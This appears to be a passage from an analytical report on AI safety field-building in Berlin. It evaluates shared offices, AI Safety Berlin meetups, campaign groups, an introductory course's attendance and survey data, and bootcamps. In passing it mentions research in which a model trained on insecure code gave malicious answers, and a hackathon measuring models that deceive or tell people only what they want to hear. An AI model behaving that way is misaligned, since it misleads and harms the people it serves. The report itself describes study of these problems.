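The remaining three areas are mainly ambitious science. Foresight funds work on brain–computer interfaces and whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer), which it argues could improve humanity's "defensive position as AI advances". It also funds research on longevity and on molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules. Foresight judges most applications partly by how much they would reduce existential risks from AI, but its mid-2026 terms exempted longevity and nanotechnology. Researchers in those two areas may therefore do excellent work at the Berlin node without contributing to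 the city's AI safety community.

Foresight used to give its larger grants to the areas closest to safety and its smaller ones to longevity and nanotechnology. The October call changed this, with three themes: community-owned computers, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The topics eligible for larger grants now included nanotechnology and brain emulation. The smaller grants were for two topics under coordination and accountability, human empowerment being one and AI insurance and open governance the other. The second topic is clearly AI safety, since it covers how independent institutions could assess the risks of AI and create better incentives. All applicants still had to address existential risk, but less of the money may now go to safety than the programme's name suggests.

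The first residents' work was similarly mixed. Nicolas's research on accountable agents is relevant to keeping AI under control. A workshop on building research agents is useful to safety researchers, but equally to anyone else who wants to automate research. Other events in the first two months dealt with online privacy and the decentralised web. The clearest contributions to AI safety came from guests. SAIGE, the national organisation, held its first in-person event at the node, and AI Safety Berlin visited regularly.

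The node's neighbour, Æthos, is a nonprofit that began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It runs a shared office for start-ups working on "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness and privacy as well as safety, and offers them advice from researchers, investors and ethicists. The two offices share a door, and in June AI Safety Berlin was about to have nine desks on the Æthos side.

### The case for Berlin

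On the day the node opened, Royes published an essay explaining why Foresight had chosen Berlin for its first European office. Some of the reasons are practical. Universal health care makes it less frightening to leave a job and start a risky project, and people who build tools for governing AI are close to EU policymakers.

Health care is an advantage over San Francisco but not over London, which German AI safety researchers are more likely to compare with Berlin. The point about policy is weaker than it sounds, because people who work on EU policy usually have to live in Brussels, some 650 kilometres away. Royes's example is a workshop that brought Max Planck researchers together with members of a Berlin district council, which has no say over European AI law. A better argument would be that Germany's federal government is in Berlin and helps decide what the EU does.

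Royes also cites Berlin's culture, arguing that people there move easily between art, software, media and research, and that the city's history of surveillance and partition helps them understand why it matters who controls information. Several groups interested in decentralised technology already meet in Berlin. One of them, ZuBerlin, brought 80 to 120 technologists to the city for two weeks, and the Internet Archive's DWeb community chose a forest an hour away for its 2026 camp. This makes Berlin attractive to an organisation that worries about a few companies controlling AI. It matters less to someone who wants to do interpretability research, who would care more about whether good interpretability researchers work there.

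Royes explains why Berlin can do without one dominant institution by comparing it to the communications networks that the engineer Paul Baran designed in the 1960s. Baran connected each point to several others so that the network would survive the loss of any one. The comparison works for a community whose members can replace one another, but AI safety is short of experienced people who can supervise newcomers, and connecting more newcomers to one another does not provide more supervisors.

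### Whether working side by side helps

Royes makes the fullest argument for putting people in the same room. It starts from affordances, features of a place that invite people to do something without making them do it. For example, two park benches that face each other invite conversation. In a shared office, people overhear one another, see what is on the whiteboard and notice when someone is stuck. Royes thinks that they learn "orders of magnitude" more about one another's work this way than on a video call, and that collaboration follows.

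Royes calls this an "operating intuition" and cites no measurements. Even if people learn much more in person, they can use what they learn only if they work on related problems. Royes would probably agree, having argued in the same essay that people come to a place because they are working on something hard and need others who understand it. By that standard, neither office is ideal. An animal welfare researcher and an AI policy researcher at Teamwork can encourage each other, but they will rarely spot a mistake in each other's work. The same is true of a cryptographer and a longevity researcher at the node.

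Two young researchers from Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing data, stopped by the node on a day when there were two extra sandwiches. By the end of lunch in the courtyard, people were discussing whether the visitors could bring a device that measures brain activity with light to the node's workshop in July. This is the node's best example of the unplanned encounters that the theory predicts, but it was a single conversation about a possible demonstration that had no obvious connection to AI safety.

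One story about Teamwork is closer to the purpose of field-building. Lucie Philippon, who joined the AI safety community while living in Berlin, started an AI safety meetup there with a friend in 2022 and held it at Teamwork. Philippon called the office "instrumental" in coming to believe that a person like her could contribute to important causes. Most offices can't point to a change like this in someone's direction. But Philippon wrote this to support a fundraising appeal, and the meetup might have done as well in a university seminar room. The phrase "while living in Berlin" also suggests that Philippon has since left.

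Other testimonials are warmer but less informative. Jack Lewars, who worked at Teamwork and gave $500, praised the wonderful people and saw "great potential for collaboration", but did not name any project that had resulted. People who found the office dull or too noisy had little reason to comment on a fundraising page, so the praise doesn't show whether most users benefited or only a few did.

Attendance figures have a different weakness, because they don't measure whether anyone came back to work or did better research as a result. At the node, 84 people signed up for Foresight Institute's first open evening in March, and the event page for the launch listed 196, probably with some overlap. The launch also offered free food, drinks and a live electronic set, while the shared working day beforehand had only 20 places. The figures do show that Foresight can attract a crowd in Berlin, which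 is useful for a new organisation to know.

A funder also has to consider what the same money could do online. Tom Barnes, who assessed grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund, supported an online EA group in 2023 partly because such groups cost much less to run. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) explains that the fund was short of money and that a group's costs probably fall faster than its benefits when it stops meeting in person. Barnes was judging EA groups in general, and he gave no data for this view either. It may be right about introductory discussions, which work tolerably well on video, but wrong about a researcher who has worked alone in a flat for a year.

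Both offices could find out more with little effort. Teamwork has more applicants than desks, so its staff could ask people they turned away for lack of space what they did next, and compare them with similar people who got in. Foresight could do the same with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The groups would be small, and the people who got in might still be stronger, but even twenty honest answers from each group would be better evidence than a guest list. The nine desks for AI Safety Berlin may be a fairer test of the theory, since the people who use them at least share a subject.

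## AI Safety Berlin and its meetups

AI Safety Berlin is a network that holds regular events for people who work on AI safety or are curious about it. It grew out of a small group that met on Saturdays in 2022 to try doing research in their free time. It now runs open evenings, shared working days and a few larger events, one of which attracted about 200 sign-ups. Most of these events introduce people to the field, the stage of the usual route into it that takes the fewest resources, but some are for people who already work in it.

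### From a research group to an open meetup

Lucie Philippon remembers starting an AI safety meetup in Berlin with a friend in 2022. The friend may have been the LessWrong user pranomostro, who posted the first public invitation, *AI Safety Berlin Kickoff Meetup* (2022). In it, pranomostro invited anyone interested to a café in Prenzlauer Berg on the evening of 23 April.

The weekly sessions that followed were for a narrower group. Pranomostro wanted people who had time nearly every week and knew the subject well enough to explain corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. The favourite plan was to spend an afternoon at a whiteboard trying to solve the alignment problem. Members could also look for flaws in one another's ideas or work through a difficult paper together.

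Some of the results are still online. *[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences*, which Philippon helped to write in May 2022, discusses how an AI system could learn what people value by watching what they do. The system might read too much into a single action and conclude that people want to raise their left arm by two centimetres on 7 May 2022, or read too little into their behaviour and conclude that they care only about money. That 7 May was a Saturday, so the example probably comes from one of the sessions, and BAIS presumably stands for Berlin AI Safety. The three writers warned that their notes were probably useless to anyone else.

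By July 2022 the research group had about five members. Once a month, after one of their sessions, they held an open meetup at a restaurant near Teamwork (pranomostro, 2022, *Berlin AI Safety Open Meetup July 2022*). By October the group was down to about three (*Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup October 2022*). The invitation for the following spring, *Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup April 2023*, was only for the monthly meetup, so the research sessions had probably ended.

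It also found new hosts. *Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup October 2023* (GuyP and Martin, 2023) invited people to Teamwork on a Monday evening, and 18 signed up, including Manuel Allgaier, who had organised EA Berlin full time a few years earlier. Most of the "Berlin AI alignment" evenings of this period were open discussions that needed no preparation. At one, Stephan Wäldchen gave a short talk about interpretability research at the Zuse Institute, a Berlin centre for mathematics and computing. At another, in the rooms of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, people could bring a laptop and show what they were working on.

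The organisers launched AI Safety Berlin and its website in early 2025. In a message that Gergő passed on to other field-builders that February, they described themselves as unfunded and working "entirely in a personal capacity". They were open to funding but not yet looking for it, and asked for supporters and co-organisers.

AI Safety Berlin has had some money since then, because it has paid for day passes and now rents desks. Its event pages don't mention a funder or salaries. The money could come from a small grant, a few donors or the organisers themselves. Allgaier is still one of the hosts. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* lists three others by first name, Alex, Trevor and Julian, and the Foresight Institute's calendar gives two of their full names, Trevor Lohrbeer and Julian Bitterlich. Guy was still an organiser in July 2025.

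### An open evening

One of the first evenings under the new name was AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* with Markov, a Berlin-based researcher at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. Doors opened at 19:15. At 19:45 Markov gave a talk about recent developments in AI, then took questions until 20:30. Attendees had ten minutes to make announcements or propose topics before splitting into small groups to talk. Such evenings usually go on until 22:30 or later.

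The organisers asked people to arrive either before the talk or at 20:30, and told them they could leave whenever they liked. This suits regulars who only want the conversation, as well as shy newcomers, who can listen to the talk and leave before the small groups form. The organisers provided snacks and suggested some optional introductory reading.

Some talks are more specialised. Guy's invitation for July 2025 announced a talk on Guy's own work for the SL5 Task Force. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the think tank RAND's term for security that could prevent even the most powerful attackers from stealing an AI model. The task force is already preparing plans and prototypes because it thinks there is no time to wait until companies have a financial reason to do so. The talk would be much more useful to a security engineer than to a newcomer, though a newcomer could easily see why a stolen model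 would be dangerous.

Other evenings are for discussing research. At one in 2025, people talked about their current projects and a new paper on "emergent misalignment", which showed that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The hosts of the earlier series sometimes posted a paper in the group chat a week ahead and set up a separate discussion for those who had read it. This suited a mixed crowd, since people who hadn't read the paper didn't have to sit through a detailed discussion of it.

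### Lunch, desks and the search for a room

The working days are for people who already have something to work on. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* in 2026, desks were available from 10:00 to 18:00 in the Æthos office, next door to the Foresight node. People could introduce themselves and their work at 13:00. Lunch was at 13:15 and cost about €10 for those who didn't bring their own. At 14:00, Ben Balde gave a talk about ControlAI, a campaign organisation.

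Remote employees, freelancers and students can fit this into a normal week, but most people with an office job can't. The organisers also welcome newcomers and suggest they say hello to one of the hosts. Lunch is probably the best time for this, since someone new to AI safety may not have much to do at a desk.

The meetups have often changed venue. In 2022 pranomostro considered holding the research sessions in the EA offices but worried about the price, since most people who worked at Teamwork still paid rent. Restaurants cost the hosts nothing. Later the open evenings moved to Teamwork, the Chaos Computer Club and the offices of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy in Friedrichshain.

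Coworking days are harder to hold without spending money. They probably began at Techspace, a commercial coworking space in Kreuzberg, where a day pass cost €29.75 including tax. For AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, participants could buy their own pass or ask the group to pay. Paying for all 15 people listed would have cost the group about €450. The group then rented desks at Machwerk, a coworking space in the old mint in the city centre, and its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk* was free for participants.

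The desks at the Æthos office are a bigger commitment, though AI Safety Berlin has not published what it pays for them. At the price Ecosia charges a few kilometres away, nine desks would cost about €2,700 a month before tax, or nearly €33,000 a year. The real rent may well be lower, but even half that would be a lot for a group that had no funding in early 2025.

### Meetings by invitation

Allgaier and Janis Hecker tried to count the people in Berlin who worked on AI governance. They found at least ten professionals and more than 30 others with relevant policy expertise and a good understanding of the subject. Many of them probably didn't know one another.

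*AI Governance Berlin* describes a separate, invitation-only evening that Allgaier and Hecker organised. Guests needed a relevant background and at least 50 hours of study or work in AI governance, though completing a governance course satisfied the hours requirement. Allgaier and Hecker invited people with current or past ties to research groups such as GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, and to Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association. Everyone introduced themselves and could propose a topic or ask for career advice, and the rest of the evening was for conversation.

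The hosts hoped for 12 to 20 guests, and the event page lists 11. That is a decent turnout if the pool is about 40 people. Someone who advises a ministry will probably learn more from ten informed people than from forty who don't yet know what alignment means. But newcomers lose a chance to meet the people best able to advise or recommend them.

### Larger events

Newcomers and professionals mix at bigger events. The *AI Futures Forum*, which BlueDot Impact ran with AI Safety Berlin, lasted from 11:00 to 18:00. It opened with talks of one to three minutes, followed by small groups on technical safety, governance and building a local community. After lunch, the participants made their own programme, and the organisers helped people with similar interests meet one-to-one. BlueDot Impact argued that AI safety needs strong communities in "middle power" countries like Germany as well as in San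 Francisco, Washington, London and Brussels.

The group also hosted a more demanding event from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it used Teamwork as a local site for a hackathon, in which teams build something over a weekend. The research organisation Apart Research chose the subject, manipulation by AI systems. According to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, participants could, for example, measure how persuasive or deceptive a model is, or build a tool that detects when a model tells people only what they want to hear. The best teams would share $2,000, present their work at a workshop in Paris and have a chance to continue it through Apart Research's fellowship. Participants leave a hackathon with a piece of work to show, as they do after a project sprint but not after a talk.

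The largest event was about Europe. *Europe 2031*, a story of about 18,000 words published on 11 June 2026, describes the continent falling behind in AI and losing much of its wealth and influence. Its writers include AI researchers, investors and people from think tanks. Science Business reported in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that they want Europe to accept "ugly trade-offs" and focus on gaining leverage.

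AI Safety Berlin and the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student group, co-hosted *Getting European AI Right* at the Hertie School, a public policy university in central Berlin. The writers Philip Fox and Maximilian Negele came to answer questions that participants had sent in online. The organisers scheduled 45 minutes for this, followed by an hour and three-quarters at tables, each with a host who worked on AI safety or policy. They planned for about 200 guests.

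A crowd of that size is impressive for a group that used to meet in a restaurant, but many of the guests may have had little interest in AI safety itself. *Europe 2031* had been in *The Economist* and *Die Zeit*, and a reader could care about its subject only out of concern for European industry. This is partly an advantage for field-building, because policy students and officials who would never come to a talk on emergent misalignment might come to this event and spend the evening at a table with someone who works on AI risk.

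### How many people come

| Date | Event | People listed | Listing by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July 2022 | Open meetup near Teamwork | 5, and 3 "maybe" | pranomostro |
| 23 October 2023 | Open meetup at Teamwork | 18, and 5 "maybe" | GuyP and Martin |
| Early 2025 | Open evening with Markov | 43 | AI Safety Berlin |
| Not dated | Governance professionals | 11 | Allgaier and Hecker |
| Not dated | AI Futures Forum | 76 | BlueDot Impact |
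| 9–11 January 2026 | Hackathon at Teamwork | 23 | AI Safety Berlin |
| 2026 | Working day with ControlAI talk | 32 | AI Safety Berlin |
| Second half of 2026 | *Europe 2031* discussion | 206 | AI Safety Berlin |

These figures are probably registration counts. The more recent events used the booking site Luma, which shows how many people are "going" before an event and how many "went" afterwards. For the evening with Markov, Luma showed 38 people "going" at one point beforehand and 43 who "went". The simplest explanation is that five more people signed up and Luma then changed the label. If so, the figures include people who registered but stayed home, and omit anyone who came without registering. The two oldest figures come from LessWrong, where the hosts told doubtful readers to just show up, so some may have come without signing up.

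The numbers also can't be added together, because regulars appear on many of the lists. Sign-ups for ordinary working days vary. AI Safety Berlin had 27 for one day at the Æthos office while registration was still open and 10 for another, and its lists at Machwerk ranged from 9 to 22 people. These figures would fit either a core of perhaps a dozen people who come repeatedly or a much larger group whose members each come once or twice. The organisers could find out which in a few minutes by comparing the email addresses in their Luma account.

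Even so, the open evenings have almost certainly grown. The difference between 5 people and 43 is too large for no-shows to explain.

### Campaigners

ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. It works mainly by briefing legislators. Its head, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year and that more than 110 British lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. By March 2026 the organisation was expanding quickly in Canada and Germany.

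ControlAI's German campaign was still new when Balde spoke in Berlin. Its American company was listed from 19 January 2026 in the Lobbyregister, the official list of groups that lobby the German parliament and government. In the register's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), the company gives its aim as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, which is much milder than a ban. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is more direct and calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority. Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democratic politician, supported the statement. At one stage it also called on Canada to negotiate an international agreement, presumably because someone had hastily adapted the Canadian text.

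PauseAI, an international protest movement with similar aims, relies more on volunteers. Its German branch joined the register nine days after ControlAI. According to the Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the branch had 101 members in January 2026 and spent nothing on lobbying in 2025. It wants international law to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also wants to require approval from an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, for training the most powerful models.

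PauseAI Germany, which hopes to persuade the federal parliament, has its address in Halle, about 150 kilometres from Berlin, and its presence in the capital seems recent. Somo's *PauseAI Berlin Get-Together & Strategy*, an entry in an events guide, announced the group's second event in the city for 12 May 2026. The plan was to socialise, discuss how to get the attention of the public and policymakers, and look for other groups to work with. There had been at least one earlier call for a street protest. Henrik Jacobsen's *AI-Safety Protest Berlin* invited people to gather outside the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which had given very little time to safety. Jacobsen did not present the protest as a PauseAI event.

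Campaigns can appeal to newcomers because anyone can write to a member of parliament right away, while a person who wants to do interpretability research may need years of training. But a civil servant or an employee of an AI company may not want to belong to a group that others associate with demands for a ban. At least in Balde's case, AI Safety Berlin invited the campaigner to give a talk and take questions. Members could then join the campaign or argue against it, and the group did not have to adopt its position.

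### What a meetup can change

Newcomers can learn about AI risk from free online courses, but they may need a meetup to meet people who could later help them. Philippon's career is a good example of this, although the decisive part of it took place in France.

In 2023 Philippon left a job in software engineering, expecting to spend years building skills and contacts. As Philippon (2025) recounts in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, it took three months to find a job organising international policy events. Philippon had ignored the advertisement because it was for a student intern with event-planning experience. Then the director of CeSIA, where Philippon had volunteered, got in touch personally and recommended Philippon to the employer, who later called this the main reason for accepting the application.

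Before getting the job, Philippon had been active in the French AI safety community for two years, and had run events for CeSIA, proofread its documents, led its meetings and looked for tasks that nobody else was doing. An online course could not have led to the job, and attending talks would not have been enough. Luck also played a part, because the employer needed a French speaker at short notice and Philippon had enough savings to accept a low salary.

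If this case is at all typical, newcomers in Berlin would gain more from helping to run AI Safety Berlin than from attending its events, because the organisers would see how the newcomers work and could recommend them. But Berlin has few AI safety organisations that could take on volunteers or hire them afterwards, so many recommendations would have to go to employers in other cities.

People who already work in the field want different things from a meetup, such as criticism of their work, news from other organisations or company. For them, success might mean doing slightly better research or staying in Berlin a year longer, neither of which would appear in a count of new careers.

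AI Safety Berlin has published no such count, and making one would be difficult for an open meetup. BlueDot Impact could estimate the effect of its 2022 course because its students had described their plans in their applications, but nobody has to apply for an open meetup. Some people sign up under a pseudonym, and the feedback form can be anonymous. Anonymity encourages honesty but makes it impossible to ask the same person again two years later. By then, anyone who has found a job will probably also have taken a course, been to a conference and had advice from many people, so the meetup's contribution would be hard to isolate. The organisers work in their spare time, and it is understandable that they spend it planning the next meetup instead.

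BlueDot Impact's 2022 course cost £7,500, or about €8,700, for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field. If renting nine desks does cost €33,000 a year and has no other benefit, the desks would have to bring in almost four such people a year to be as cost-effective. A monthly open evening in a borrowed room, with €100 worth of snacks each time, would have to bring in one every seven years.

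## AI Safety Collab, a German introductory course

The German organisers of AI Safety Collab, an introductory course on AI safety, counted applicants, attendance and completions for two rounds, in winter 2023 and summer 2024. These are the best published figures on any German field-building programme. They show where the course lost people, but it is much harder to tell from them how the course affected those who stayed.

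### How the course works

The course is for students, recent graduates and professionals who are new to the subject. Participants take either an alignment track or a governance track, read at home and discuss the reading once a week in a small group led by a volunteer moderator. They can also do a project. AIS Collab Germany, which organized the two rounds, says the course takes two to three hours a week.

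That was probably a little low. Participants who answered the team's survey prepared for about 135 minutes a week in the first round and 145 in the second, so with the discussion the total must often have exceeded three hours. The organisers later recommended telling applicants more clearly how much time the course takes.

Most groups met online. The winter round had 16 moderators, about ten online groups and two to four in-person groups. The summer round had nine moderators, eight online groups and one in-person group. That works out to about five people per group in winter and seven in summer, before anyone dropped out.

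According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, the summer round used material from the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's open textbook. The German team's textbook, presumably the Atlas, was not quite ready, so the team recommended established readings such as BlueDot Impact's until it was.

### Where the course lost people

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
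| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Lost before the first session | 55 (47% of applicants) | 23 (28% of applicants) |
| Lost after attending at least once | 33 (52% of participants) | 22 (37% of participants) |
| Finished, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |

Almost none of the early losses were due to rejections. In summer the organisers turned down one person out of 83, and in winter more than 95 per cent of applicants had a confirmed place. The organisers recommended asking people when they were free before forming groups, which suggests that some of the no-shows were in groups that met when they weren't available.

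The summer round had 35 fewer applicants than the winter round but only three fewer participants. Perhaps most of the missing applicants would not have taken part anyway. If so, field-builders should not read much into changes in application numbers.

Attendance fell steadily in winter, from about 90 per cent in the first week to about 40 per cent in the eighth. In summer it started at 78 per cent, fell to about 38 per cent in the sixth or seventh week and ended at about 48 per cent. That final figure is about 29 of the 60 people, but 38 finished, so about nine of those who finished must have missed the last session. The organisers don't define what counted as finishing.

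Some courses that use the Atlas have a stricter standard for certificates. CeSIA says they commonly require attendance at 80 per cent or more of sessions, active participation, and a final project or equivalent. Under a strict reading of these requirements, at most two of the 38 people who finished in summer would have earned a certificate.

The shortage of projects matters more than the missed sessions, because a project is the next stage of the usual route into the field. At most six of the 123 people who attended the two rounds (about 5 per cent) submitted one. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that on BlueDot Impact's alignment course that began in June 2024, half of the participants completed a project and 67 per cent attended the eighth session. BlueDot Impact turns many applicants away, so its participants were probably keener from the start.

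The German organisers wanted to make exercises and final projects compulsory, offer a small prize and set a higher standard for certificates. Participants who stayed would probably complete more projects, but some who now finish the course would presumably drop out.

Fifteen people finished each track in winter, but in summer 32 finished the alignment track and only six finished the governance track. The organisers did not publish how many people started each track, so it is unclear whether fewer people started the governance track in summer or more dropped out.

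Organising took nine to ten hours for each person who finished, which the team considers similar to other introductory programmes. The total was 270 to 300 hours for the winter round and 340 to 380 for the summer round, or roughly two months of full-time work for each. It is unclear whether this includes all of the moderators' time. If it does, the course would have cost about €300 for each person who finished, at a notional wage of €30 an hour, compared with about €510 a student for BlueDot Impact's 2022 course.

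### A quarter of eight people

The organisers estimate that 25 to 50 per cent of participants would not have engaged with AI safety without the course, and that about 25 per cent were interested in a long-term career in the field.

Both estimates come from surveys with few responses, about 18 from the 63 participants in winter and about 8 from the 60 in summer. A quarter of the summer respondents is only about two people, so one different answer would have changed the result to 12.5 or 37.5 per cent.

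Even if the eight had been a random sample of a large group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for two out of eight runs from about 3 to 65 per cent. For the winter estimate of 50 per cent, or roughly nine out of 18, it runs from 26 to 74 per cent. The share of people who would not otherwise have engaged seems to have halved between the two rounds, but the samples are so small that this could easily be chance.

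Nor were the respondents a random sample. The main survey came at the end of the course, when many of the people who had lost interest were gone. How much this matters depends on what the others would have answered. For the career question, the possibilities look like this:

| If the people who did not answer were ... | Winter 2023: planning a career | Summer 2024: planning a career |
| --- | --- | --- |
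| as likely as respondents to plan one | 16 of 63 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| half as likely | 10 of 63 (16%) | 8 or 9 of 60 (14%) |
| not planning one at all | 4 or 5 of 63 (7%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |

The middle row is a guess, but it seems more realistic than the other two. People who stop coming after three weeks may still want to work in AI safety, but they are probably less likely to than people who finish the course and fill in a form.

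The error in the other claim could go in either direction. The people most willing to answer a survey may be enthusiasts who would have found BlueDot Impact's courses on their own. If so, the survey understates how many newcomers the course reached. But newcomers who left early can't have got much out of it.

Participants also have to guess what they would have done without the course. Someone who had never heard of BlueDot Impact in October might well have come across it by March. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot Impact's courses, warned in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic", and thought organisers would therefore never know which later steps the course had caused.

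The organisers did not publish the most useful number, which is how many people both planned a career in AI safety and were unlikely to have found the subject otherwise. In summer it was at most two of the eight respondents. There is some reason to expect a small overlap, since people who want a career in a field have usually already gone looking for it.

Few larger programmes have published better evaluations. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes had published, including MATS and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison with non-participants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Collab was not among the 17. Its German team gave the number of replies and called the results "indicative rather than definitive", but it also described the response as moderate when only eight of 60 people had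 replied.

The course scored best on community, which respondents rated 8.9 out of 10 in winter and 9.1 in summer, even though nearly all the groups met online. Weekly video calls can apparently create some of the company that Berlin's shared offices offer, at least for people who stay to the end. Respondents gave lower scores for how likely they were to recommend the course, at about 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer.

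### From a plan to a job

The organisers' summary says that about a quarter of participants had plans for a long-term career in AI safety, but the results for each round describe more modest plans. In winter these could include an internship or a thesis, and in summer people planned to "explore career trajectories related to AI Safety". The count might therefore have included a computer science student who intended to write a thesis on interpretability and then join a car company.

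There is no published figure for how many of these people found a job, so this estimate uses invented rates to give an idea of the scale. If people who did not answer were half as likely to plan a career in AI safety as those who did, there were 18 or 19 planners over the two rounds. If one in five of them found a job in the field, that would be about four people. If a quarter to a half of those four would not have entered the field otherwise, the course would have added one or two people for about 650 hours of organising.

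That would still be a good result, since even 650 hours is only about four months of one person's work and a career can last decades. But with a success rate of one in twenty, the two rounds together would probably have added nobody.

The organisers recommended a follow-up survey three months after the course and a "personal action plan" to help participants decide what to do next. No such survey seems to have appeared. Few participants, especially students, would have found jobs within three months, but a survey would show who had applied for a fellowship or started a project.

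Thomas-Walters proposes comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, a test that would also suit Berlin's shared offices. Much of this needs no survey, because a job at an AI safety organisation is usually visible on LinkedIn. The course rejected only one applicant in the two rounds, so it has no such group, but another 77 people applied and never came to a session. They were probably less committed than the participants, so comparing the two groups would make the course look more effective than it was. But if the participants were no more likely than the no-shows to be working in AI safety two years later, that would be strong evidence that the course had made little difference.

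### From a German course to an international one

The course became much larger in spring 2025, when it had 372 applicants, accepted 312 and placed 236 in groups. It had little publicity except through established local groups. According to CeSIA, participants came from more than 30 countries.

The organisers describe this as roughly fivefold growth since summer 2024, though by their own numbers applications grew about 4.5-fold and participants about fourfold. They also thought accepted applicants had become slightly more likely to take part, at 76 per cent compared with 73. But the 2025 figure counts everyone assigned to a group, while the 2024 figure counts only people who came to at least one session. The improvement disappears if as few as 9 of the 236 people assigned in 2025 never attended.

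A breakdown of 234 participants by location shows that little of the growth was in Germany. London had 32, Paris 15, Berlin 12, Moscow 10 and Bengaluru 9. No other German city is listed, but the breakdown covers only about half of the participants, so there may have been a few more in Munich or Aachen. If most of the 60 people in the summer 2024 round lived in Germany, the course may well have had fewer participants there after it quadrupled in size.

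Local groups in other countries account for some of this. The partners CeSIA lists include the non-German groups Safe AI London, AI Safety Hungary, EA Norway and Paperclip Minimizers, which is Russian-speaking and probably brought in the people from Moscow.

The case for a joint course is that it saves local organisers a lot of work. The Field Building Blog's *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* compares running a local group to running a small educational nonprofit, and notes that almost every university group spends much of the semester on its introductory course. A central team can handle applications and timetables for all the groups. A member with no time to lead a group can still moderate one or two discussions, which helps when the main organiser moves away.

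BlueDot Impact had tried something similar and was less enthusiastic. One of its staff replied that involving a third party could create more work than it saved, because local groups wanted their own readings, translations or facilitators, and because there was one more organisation to coordinate with whenever a facilitator fell ill. The Field Building Blog answered that AI Safety Collab had already managed with fairly uniform courses, and that most groups would accept a standard course in return for the help.

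They may both be right. A standard course saves work if local groups don't mind losing their own version, but the German team had wanted to add readings on German and EU governance. Students in Germany also need dates that fit their semester. In 2025, ENAIS, which now runs AI Safety Collab, scheduled a second round from 4 August to 27 October, and most German universities have no lectures for much of that time. SAIGE considered running a joint course with AI Safety Collab to fit the German semester, but prioritised its own incubator, partly because nobody knew how effective such a course was.

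Few results are available for later rounds, and the organisers' report has no attendance, completion or project figures for spring 2025. When AI Safety Collab invited local groups to join that round, it advertised a completion rate of 63 per cent and satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. The completion rate matches that of the German summer round (38 out of 60), but the winter rate was only 48 per cent. The satisfaction figure matches the winter score for community, which is a different measure from satisfaction. ENAIS advertised both figures again for the August round, after the spring round should have ended.

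The next round ran from 26 January to 1 March 2026. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* describes an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, much shorter than the earlier international rounds, which had eight weeks and an optional four-week project. It advertises a completion rate of 54 per cent "in recent cohorts", satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10 and "strong early-career transitions", but does not define completion or say how many people changed careers. More people will probably finish a course that is half as long, so future completion rates will be hard to compare with the German ones.

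A local organiser of the joint course needs only two to ten hours a week while recruiting and at most three once the discussions start. Facilitators are unpaid. *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, a listing on an effective altruism website, mentions backing from Lightspeed Grants, but ENAIS told a prospective facilitator that it did not have the funds to pay anyone for that round.

### ML4Good's bootcamps in Germany

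ML4Good has held at least two of its free bootcamps in Germany. Participants spend about as many hours on AI safety in ten days as they would in several months of AI Safety Collab, and it is harder for them to drop out unnoticed.

The 2024 camp took place in a large house in the countryside. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's blog post, lists 25 participants, mostly from Europe, with five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. The participants included students, researchers and entrepreneurs, in subjects ranging from physics to linguistics. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by another participant, describes a programme split about equally between technical and other work, with no weekend off. In the technical half, participants attended lectures on how language models work and how developers train and test them, then wrote a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.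 In the other half, they discussed governance, forecasts of AI progress and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The second participant thought nobody could become "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in ten days. For them, the greatest benefit was time to think about what to do next among other motivated people, followed by the friendships. The first participant said many people later applied to programmes such as MATS or formed teams for hackathons. As far as anyone knows, this is more than most of AI Safety Collab's participants did, but applying to MATS doesn't mean getting in. ML4Good doesn't appear to have published separate results for its German camps.

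Bootcamps are far more selective and more expensive than the course. In an interview with Gergő Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, said that a typical camp received 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. ML4Good interviewed around 40 people and cared more about their motivation and plans than their technical background. The average camp cost about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, mostly for staff. BlueDot Impact's 2022 course cost €8,700 for each person it added to the field. To match that, a camp would have to add three or four of its 20 participants.

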